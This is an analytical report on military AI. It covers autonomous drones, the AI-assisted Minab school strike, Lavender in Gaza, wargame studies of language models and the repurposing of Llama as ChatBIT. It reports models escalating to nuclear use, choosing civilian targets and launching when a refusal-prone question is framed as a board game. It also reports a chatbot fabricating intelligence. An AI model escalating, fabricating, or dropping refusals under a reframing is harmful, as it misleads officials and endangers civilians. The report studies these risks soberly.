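The evidence for an earlier claimed "first" was much weaker than headlines suggested. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that convoys and retreating fighters in Libya had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" the year before by combat drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

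The panel did not say that this was the first time an autonomous drone had attacked people, as many news stories reported, or that the drone had killed someone, as some suggested. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets during that attack, and "remotely engaged" could equally describe a drone with a human pilot. STM later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had a reputation to protect.

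Many readers took the panel's description of the weapon's capabilities as an account of what it had done. The same caution applies in Ukraine. A drone with recognition software may be able to select targets, but only a record of that flight would prove that it selected a particular one. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia at least had wreckage and code to examine.

### Why an army accepts frequent failures

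These drones miss a quarter of the time, so nobody could field them if weapons had to be free of risk. Ukraine wants them because the alternative misses far more often. Russia has many more soldiers, and a failed attack on an armoured vehicle may let the vehicle reach a Ukrainian trench. The guidance is also cheap, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

When a drone misses its target and hits nothing else, the army loses only a cheap drone, but a drone that hits a house instead can harm the people inside. Molfar and AIN warn that large numbers of cheap weapons can make up for a 25 per cent error rate. This is true for the attacker, but using more drones also leads to more errors, which puts people nearby at greater risk.

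### Limits on area, time and target type

Commanders can reduce this danger by limiting where a drone searches, how long it searches and what it may attack. Suppose it looks at *N* civilian vehicles and has the same independent chance *e* of mistaking each one for a military target. If it doesn't find a real target first, then:

**chance of attacking a civilian vehicle = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N***

If a drone mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, it has about a 2 per cent chance of attacking one over a trench line with two nearby. The same drone with the same software has about an 87 per cent chance of doing so over a town with 200.

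Limits help by reducing *e* or *N*. If the drone may attack only tanks, which look less like cars, the error rate might fall to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a wrong attack in the town would fall to about 18 per cent. Halving the search area would then cut it to about 10 per cent. During a shorter search, fewer vehicles drive through the area and friendly troops have less time to move into it unexpectedly. These numbers are only illustrative, and snow or an unfamiliar type of van could cause many errors at once.

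The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Their argument is more plausible over an empty stretch of front than in a city. Terminal guidance is a comparatively safe use of autonomy because a person chooses the one target and the drone guides itself only over a short distance, for a few seconds. Some governments want a treaty to require limits on weapons that search for targets themselves.

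Ukraine's 2024 test limited the area of attack but apparently not the type of target. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Even where no civilians remain, the law protects medics and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot who sees raised hands on the video can call off the attack, but a drone instructed to attack everyone will not stop. Recognising soldiers by their weapons would not solve this, because a surrendering soldier may still have a rifle on his back.

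Limits also do not protect civilians from a commander who chooses to attack them or the places they use. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drones in Zaporizhzhia had a narrow search area and a specific type of target, and those limits directed them towards propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. More accurate software could have killed more people there.

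## AI-assisted targeting and the school strike in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates that people give them, so nothing on board chose the school. The mistake was in the target list. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had prepared that list with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI platform for analysing intelligence and managing targets.

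### How Maven turns data into proposed targets

Project Maven started in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to recognise objects in drone video. It now puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence records on one map. Recognition software marks objects that might be military, such as vehicles or missile launchers, and users call each mark a detection. An operator can move a detection into a digital queue, where staff add intelligence, pick a weapon and seek approval. In a March video described by KTVZ, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections by hand.

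Staff can also load a site into Maven from an existing intelligence database, even if no sensor has detected it. The Minab compound seems to have been added this way. Maven then helps to sort the candidate targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

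People can catch an error at several points. An analyst can check whether the software labelled a detection correctly. Intelligence staff should confirm that a site still has a military use, while others compare it with lists of protected places and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A commander then approves or rejects the target. Because Maven only supports that decision, it needs no senior review. Early in the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newswav reported.

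The value of those decisions depends partly on how long people have to make them. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described an Army corps that used Maven in exercises. About 20 people did targeting work comparable to what a cell of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If those 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

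### The strike and its death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school once lay inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, but the base was still less than 100 yards away, Air Force Times reports. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present on the day of the strike and that three missiles hit the compound, while Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, says that two hit the school.

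Sources give different death tolls. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Most earlier reports gave higher figures. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in March, Air Force Times at least 168, and Iran's ambassador to the UN at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The UN count is probably the best available, since it came from outside investigators who had more than six months to work on it.

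President Trump at first blamed Iran, saying that its munitions were inaccurate. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, and that their failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". A senior administration official replied that the United States does not target civilians, but this does not answer the finding, because a force can be reckless without meaning to hit a school.

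### What went wrong

The most detailed public account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which Torpey summarises. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures. The first was that US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Yet a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

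An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who put the strike together therefore never saw the remarks. Some press accounts say that the military ignored warnings, but the file these staff worked from contained none, so telling them to take warnings more seriously would not have helped.

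Staff then entered the compound into Maven along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. According to the officials, some people at Central Command relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old records or contradictions, although it is unclear why they thought it would. This is a form of automation bias. Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed a false alarm, these users seem to have taken the lack of an alarm as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

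The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmation. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had also lost about 90 per cent of their staff in recent years, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch.

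Five minutes of checking might well have been enough to find a school that was on Google Maps. At that rate, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work. A team of ten could do that in a little over eight hours, but one person would need two working weeks, which gives a rough idea of the effect of the staff cuts.

Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it was "not responsible for the underlying data". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Palantir's software may not have malfunctioned, because omitting a check that nobody asked for is not a malfunction. But software can contribute to deaths without malfunctioning, as Patriot's did when it followed its rules and labelled a Tornado as a missile, which contributed to the deaths of two people. Since the strike, Palantir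 has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. If so, AI might have prevented the Minab strike had someone asked for these functions sooner.

### Claude's role

Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, although the Trump administration had just moved to ban the company's products. There is no public evidence that anyone used Claude on the Minab target, and none that rules it out. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

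The military's investigators have examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, according to Futurism. In preliminary findings, they called it "unlikely" that new tools such as Claude were the primary cause, according to a New York Times report summarised in torre.news' *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*. This does not rule out a smaller role. A language model that only summarised the old record would have repeated its mistake, while one instructed to compare the record with public sources might have detected the school.

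A language model can also introduce false information. Torpey mentions another incident, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that fabricated a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. By contrast, the published accounts of Minab trace the false information there to records that people had failed to update.

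### The Pentagon's unreleased findings

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that it had hit the school. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Around the same time, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

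Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The official investigation was still open on 10 November, according to the Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026). Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had not released its findings. By then, more than 160 members of Congress had asked for answers.

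Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. Some may prefer to blame a contractor's software rather than their colleagues, and others may want to protect a system the Pentagon now depends on.

### More targets and less time for each

Targeting software, like a cheap guided munition, can lead to more wrong strikes overall even if each strike is more accurate. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Iran. If a staff without AI picks 50 targets and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes one wrong strike. If the same staff uses AI to pick 1,000 targets and only 1 per cent are wrong, it makes ten. To get back to one, it would have to cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent.

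The next thing to ask is how long somebody can spend checking each target. Ten reviewers who each work ten hours have 6,000 minutes between them. That allows two hours for each of 50 targets but only six minutes for each of 1,000. The number of wrong strikes depends on what the reviewers manage to do in that time:

**expected wrong strikes = targets proposed × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss**

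Suppose that 2 per cent of the software's 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If reviewers catch half of these 20 errors, ten wrong strikes will remain, but if they are hurried and catch only one in ten, there will be 18. The software's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people will die by mistake. Nobody has published how long reviewers spent checking each target on the first day of the Iran war.

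An army does not have to use faster software to strike more targets. If Maven saves an analyst two hours on a target file, the analyst can spend those hours looking for schools, and the force can still strike 50 targets. Extra strikes may also replace cruder attacks or shorten a war. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. Commanders decide whether to use the saved time for checks or for more targets, and at the start of a war they have strong reasons to choose more targets.

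### Lavender in Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, officers reportedly had far less than six minutes. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Unlike Maven, which handled a place at Minab, Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known militants, such as their contacts and phone use. Abraham's sources said that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

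According to these sources, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and approved it for wide use. The other 10 per cent had only a loose connection to militants, or none. Some shared a militant's name, and others were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone it had marked.

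Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but miss a man who happened to share a militant's name.

Abraham's sources said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the army often attacked these men at home with their families. Under those rules, many civilians would have died even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

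The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the requirements of international law. The military's account and Abraham's could both be partly true, because requiring analysts to examine each target does not ensure that they do it carefully. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the military has not released records that would show how long the examinations took. Just Security cites reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

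If Abraham's account is right, the case for blaming AI is stronger in Gaza than in Minab. His sources said that the list of people the army could attack at home used to be for senior commanders, and that officers investigated each suspect at length before adding him. Lavender made it practical to mark thousands of junior suspects, and it produced some of the false identifications.

### The hearing in Washington

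On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, because AI also reduces the time people have to step in. Their concerns went beyond weapons that select their own targets, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They appear to have been speaking at a hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that cannot pass laws. The hearing's five witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and its record includes Abraham's article.

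The cases support the point about time, although Amnesty and Human Rights Watch already campaign against autonomous weapons and their concern was to be expected. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and AI that controls it. People approved the strike in Minab, and by all accounts they approved those in Gaza, so the AI in both cases would count as support. The distinction helps assign responsibility, but it gives little protection if the person approving a strike has only 20 seconds to decide or relies on a ten-year-old file.

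### Did AI add the risk?

Those who blame AI for Minab argue that it made the scale and haste of the attack possible. Maven cut hours of work to minutes, Central Command attacked more than 1,000 targets in a day, and some staff trusted the system to find problems it did not check for. They say a slower process would have produced a shorter target list, and someone might have looked at the school.

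According to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that human error caused the strike. On this view, the agencies failed to update their records, the Pentagon cut the staff who might have noticed, and the administration demanded a huge first day of strikes. Investigators also told The New York Times that checks can fail early in any conflict, when staff must process many targets quickly.

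Armed forces certainly made this kind of mistake before they had AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that officers had estimated the agency's position from street numbers on parallel streets. The databases that should have exposed the error still had the embassy at an address it had left about three years earlier. An intelligence officer had doubts about the building, but they never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. (China's government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.)

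In both the Belgrade and Minab strikes, accurate weapons hit the coordinates they were given, the records were years out of date, and a colleague's observation did not lead to a correction. The Belgrade target was the only one the CIA proposed in the whole campaign, so a long target list can't explain the mistake. Old records were enough to get people killed in Belgrade without any AI or great hurry.

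This shows that such a disaster can happen without AI, but AI could still make one more likely. On the public evidence, it seems most likely that the school was on the target list because of old data and stayed there because of haste, which Maven made easier. How much of the risk came from AI depends on what Central Command would have done that day without Maven. It might have attacked fewer targets and checked them better. Or it might have attacked just as many from a cruder list, in which case Maven added little risk and may even have reduced it.

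War plans from before Central Command used Maven would help to decide between these possibilities. If they already listed the compound as a first-day target, the software's recommendation probably changed nothing. The orders for the opening assault could show whether commanders chose 1,000 targets because Maven could handle that many, or chose the number first. Maven's logs, if they are detailed enough, would show who opened the Minab file and for how long. An audit could compare strikes staff prepared with and without Maven, but it would have to cover thousands of strikes if only about one in 1,000 was wrong.

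Some of this evidence may not exist. When reporters and others asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians and reportedly involved AI, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played any part, according to Tech Policy Press.

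## Language models in simulated international crises

Researchers can run an invented crisis hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, whereas they cannot rerun the first day of the Iran war without Maven. Since 2024 several groups have had large language models play the leaders of states, or advise them, and counted how often the models chose force. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. But military staff already use these models to summarise intelligence and help with planning, so a tendency towards force could affect the options that reach a commander.

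### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the game that much of the later work copies. One language model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day it wrote private reasoning for each country and picked actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model then wrote a summary of the consequences, which the countries received the next day. Each of five models played the game ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

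They put every action into one of six categories of severity, numbered from 1 to 6, and scored it like this:

**score of an action = 2^category − 4**

De-escalation scores −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, military posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country's escalation score for the day is the sum of the scores for its actions. The weights are a matter of judgement, and different kinds of behaviour can produce the same total. For example, a country that makes one non-violent escalation and two acts of military posturing scores 20 without using violence.

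All five models escalated early, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the four models with safety training. Its average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. About 0.2 per cent of its actions there were nuclear, and the rate for Llama-2-Chat was similar, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had no training to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

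The researchers gave some countries the goal of overturning the existing order even in the neutral scenario, so it wasn't entirely neutral. Because no people played the game, it can't show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president, and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for the newer GPT-4o.

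The models were more cautious than the experts in some respects. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon to find targets. After taking de-escalatory actions in the first move, the experts still took aggressive ones in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. With so few human teams, the difference between GPT-4 and the experts may be due to chance.

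The simulated discussions were much less realistic. The imaginary advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their recommendations. A staff that used these models to predict how different foreign leaders would react could have been badly misled.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

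At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. All-out war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, which a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

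Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. But the deadline scenarios also contained different text. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

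The rules of the game also rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated was often just playing well. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and territory decided the winner, regardless of how many people would have died. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon.

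Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used no such scoring. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises. They put real countries into the scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

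Some of the gap between these results comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's two-player games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so each involved about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would have included it. That is still far below 95 per cent, and the rest of the difference probably reflects the scoring, the scenarios and how each side reacted to the other.

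Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and a non-nuclear option on others. An official who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect real countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

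The language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics, but the model often mentioned the moral consequences when reasoning in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

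### What the models chose to bomb

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's game to study targeting. Six countries fought an air war over 14 turns, and 15 of the 30 available actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on places with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Three models each played 30 games.

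LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.5 such strikes per game, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. The models differed much less in their use of strikes on dual-use targets, with 15 to 17 per game. Attacks on these targets can be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

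Six countries each taking three actions a turn can make as many as 252 choices per game. Choosing at random would have produced 42 strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA mostly avoided them. But international humanitarian law forbids every deliberate attack on civilians, and at LLaMA's rate of about 1.4 per cent, about 14 of every 1,000 recommendations would be strikes on civilian targets.

An officer should notice if software recommends bombing a refugee camp. In Minab the danger was harder to see, because the target file described a school as part of a military compound. Drinkall's benchmark labels every target correctly, so it measures which targets a model will select but gives little evidence of whether the model would catch an error like the one in Minab.

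Drinkall also gave each strike on a dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that testing a model with single questions could miss behaviour that appears during a long operation. The study had no human baseline, and Drinkall acknowledges that a menu where half the options were strikes may have encouraged the models to use them.

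### Can a better set-up prevent escalation?

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict these models are premature, and that the alarming results came from using them without sensible precautions. They replayed Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tried two changes that need no technical background.

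One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. The other change was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. A "context" version summarised research on how conflicts escalate. A "planning" version asked the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking its rivals, and a "de-escalation" version asked it to think about ways to reduce risk. They ran each set-up ten times.

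| Set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.4 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Context added | 5.9 | 8% |
| Planning prompt | 4.6 | 28% |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.8 | 57% |

Both the lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country per game to zero.

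Lowering a model's temperature makes its rare choices rarer and its common choices more common. In a simplified case with two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to *T* raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model would pick a nuclear strike 1 per cent of the time at temperature 1. The odds are 1 to 99, and at temperature 0.5 they become 1 to 9,801, so the model would almost never pick the strike. But if it would pick escalation 60 per cent of the time, the same change raises that to 69 per cent, and a temperature near zero makes escalation almost certain. A low temperature would also make many copies of a model more likely to give the same bad advice at once, which is a common-mode failure.

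The evidence for the two changes is encouraging but limited. Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected a model with little safety training to escalate quickly. But its score before any changes was lower than those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in Rivera's version, so the test may have been easier than they intended. Ten games without a nuclear strike are also compatible with a true rate of about one strike in every four games. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a country that always backed down would score very well.

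Instructions don't always have the intended effect. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a simulated dispute over Greenland, cites research in which telling a model to be unbiased could worsen its geopolitical bias. Users can also push a model towards escalation. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points, though most models barely changed.

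It would be foolish not to use precautions this easy. But they work only while every user keeps them in place, so they are a weak reason to drop other restrictions.

### Do these games predict real behaviour?

People may play a wargame recklessly because nobody will die. A language model has nothing at stake in either a game or a real war, so any difference in its behaviour between the two depends on differences in the text it receives. Rivera's group told the models that their actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but a scenario with countries called Red and Purple hardly resembles a real intelligence briefing. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, yet all nine would make the same decision when it was presented as a move in a board game. A refusal or a launch in one setting is therefore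 poor evidence of what a model would do in another, such as when advising an official.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of Payne's open-ended games and in all of Payne's games with deadlines, and launched in every English run of Touchent's game. The rates depend as much on the games as on the model, so no single figure describes how dangerous the model is. An army would need to test its own system, with its own instructions and documents.

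These experiments also mostly leave out the officers who would read the advice. Officers might reject a reckless suggestion, or accept it because the model had been right for months, as Patriot crews did with their computer. A more useful experiment would give officers the same realistic crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

The models that Rivera's and Lamparth's groups tested are long out of date, and none of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. The studies also don't show whether newer models are safer, because each group used a different game as well as different models. Running the same game on successive models would help. Better reasoning may not be enough by itself to make models safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which it did not reduce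 catastrophic behaviour. From 2024 to 2026, studies have continued to find that small changes to the set-up can produce large changes in the decision, which is a good reason for caution even if current models turn out to be less prone to escalate on average.

### The "flash war" argument

Each turn in Rivera's game stood for a day, which would give a government time to overrule its software. Some analysts, including Scharre, worry about a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. Simple rules for returning fire could be enough to cause this, even without language models.

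The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. An investment firm began using a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep the firm's sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, high-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9 per cent on the day, and most of the fall happened within minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m. US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used fake orders to mislead the market.

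In war, automated systems could together produce a result nobody wanted, even if each did exactly what its owner intended. Rival armies, like rival traders, keep their software secret, so neither side can test how the two systems will interact. An enemy, or a third country that wants the two sides to fight, can also feed the systems false signals.

Speed alone does not cause escalation, however. Suppose each side answers an attack with *r* times the force it has just suffered:

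**force after *n* exchanges = initial force × *r*^*n***

If *r* is 1.2, force grows 38-fold over twenty exchanges. That takes nearly three weeks at one exchange a day, but under two minutes at one every five seconds. If *r* is 0.8, force falls to about 1 per cent of its original level over the same number of exchanges, and faster systems reach that level sooner. The danger comes from combining speed with a tendency to hit back harder. Payne's games suggest that some language models have that tendency, at least when the rules reward it.

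The comparison with markets exaggerates the danger in several ways. Trades take a fraction of a second, but aircraft and missiles need time to reach their targets, and launchers run out of ammunition. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or between drones and air defences that are already close together. Trading firms also have to let their programs respond within milliseconds to make money, while a government can let its software shoot down incoming missiles without letting it attack the country that fired them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep their word, an automated exchange could not become a nuclear war unless a person decided to use those weapons.

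In other ways, the comparison understates the risk. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, and after the flash crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can impose a pause on two armies or undo a missile strike that has killed people. Share prices also recovered partly because buyers saw bargains. After an attack, public anger may push leaders to escalate further, though fear of a wider war can hold them back.

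There have been no known flash wars, and the market crash can't be used to estimate how likely one is. But a feedback loop continues only if both sides keep responding. If one side requires a person to approve any attack on the other's territory, the automatic exchange stops at least until that person decides. The side that waits may suffer more damage, so its leaders will find the delay easier to accept if their forces can survive the first attacks.

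## Whether language models can be held to beneficial use: the Llama case

Companies built the models used in those simulated crises mainly for civilian customers. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's military had turned one such model, Llama, into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had made Llama available to download under a licence that prohibited military use. The case bears on a common argument against using AI in defence, which is that nothing fundamental confines general-purpose models to beneficial use.

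### What the researchers built

The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a military language model that six researchers presented in a June 2024 paper. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They further trained a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer military questions, and planned to explore its use in command decisions. They did not say whether the PLA had put it into service.

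ChatBIT was probably less impressive than some coverage suggested. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* credits it with about 90 per cent of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. But *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) attributes that figure to Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, which ChatBIT beat in the researchers' own tests. The researchers scored answers largely by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, so an answer could score well and still get a crucial date or location wrong.

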